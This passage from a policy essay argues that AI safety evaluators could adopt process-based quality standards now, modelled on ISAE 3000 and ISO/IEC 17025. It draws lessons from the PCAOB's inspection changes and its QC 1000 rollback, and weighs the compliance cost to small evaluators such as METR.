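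Supporters of early standards reply that rules about process do not have to prescribe a test. ISO/IEC 17025 works this way, and so does ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on matters other than historical accounts. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that ISAE 3000 already provides the structure AI needs. ISAE 3000 separates, for example, the party that commissions the work from the party responsible for what is examined. BABL AI sells AI audits and would benefit if customers agreed, but its argument is sound as far as structure goes. Illinois will need something similar, because it asks auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which AI safety does not yet have.

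The failures of July 2026 support the reply. Evaluators could check that test environments are isolated, approve the risk again for each new model and monitor tests live without settling any dispute about elicitation or scoring. These requirements don't depend on any current benchmark.

Process rules are much weaker protection against invalid tests, as the failed vetting of FrontierMath showed. A rule that evaluators must validate their methods doesn't settle what counts as validation. For tests of dangerous abilities, a reviewer might accept a trial with planted flaws or agreement with another body's results, but both can miss problems. An accreditor could reasonably approve how a body runs and records its biological tests while refusing to vouch for what the scores mean.

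The PCAOB is itself about to rely more on process. Its chair, Jim Logothetis, wants inspections to focus on firms' systems of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to confirm how those systems work, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*. A good argument for this is that a better system improves every audit, not only the ones inspectors read. But a firm can have excellent written procedures and still not check how a client divides up its contract prices, and inspectors who open fewer files will find fewer such cases.

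The board has also weakened an outside check on those systems. QC 1000, the quality-control standard it adopted in 2024, required the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate their quality control. In June 2026 the board proposed dropping that requirement (Corso 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in September it did so. According to Accounting Today, George Botic, the only current board member who had voted for the original standard, objected. He saw good reasons for the other changes but not for that one.

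Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the SEC approved the revised standard on 2 November. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, the date the PCAOB originally set. That is more than two years after the board first adopted it, even though the profession has long experience of writing standards. AI evaluators that waited for their methods to settle before writing standards would probably go without them for much longer.

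They could begin with a short list of rules and revise it every year. A long list would burden small evaluators more than large ones. One full-time quality manager would be nearly 3 per cent of METR's staff of about 35, but a negligible share of KPMG's. If the rules took several people away from testing, some small evaluators might stop doing evaluations, and developers would have fewer independent organisations to choose from.
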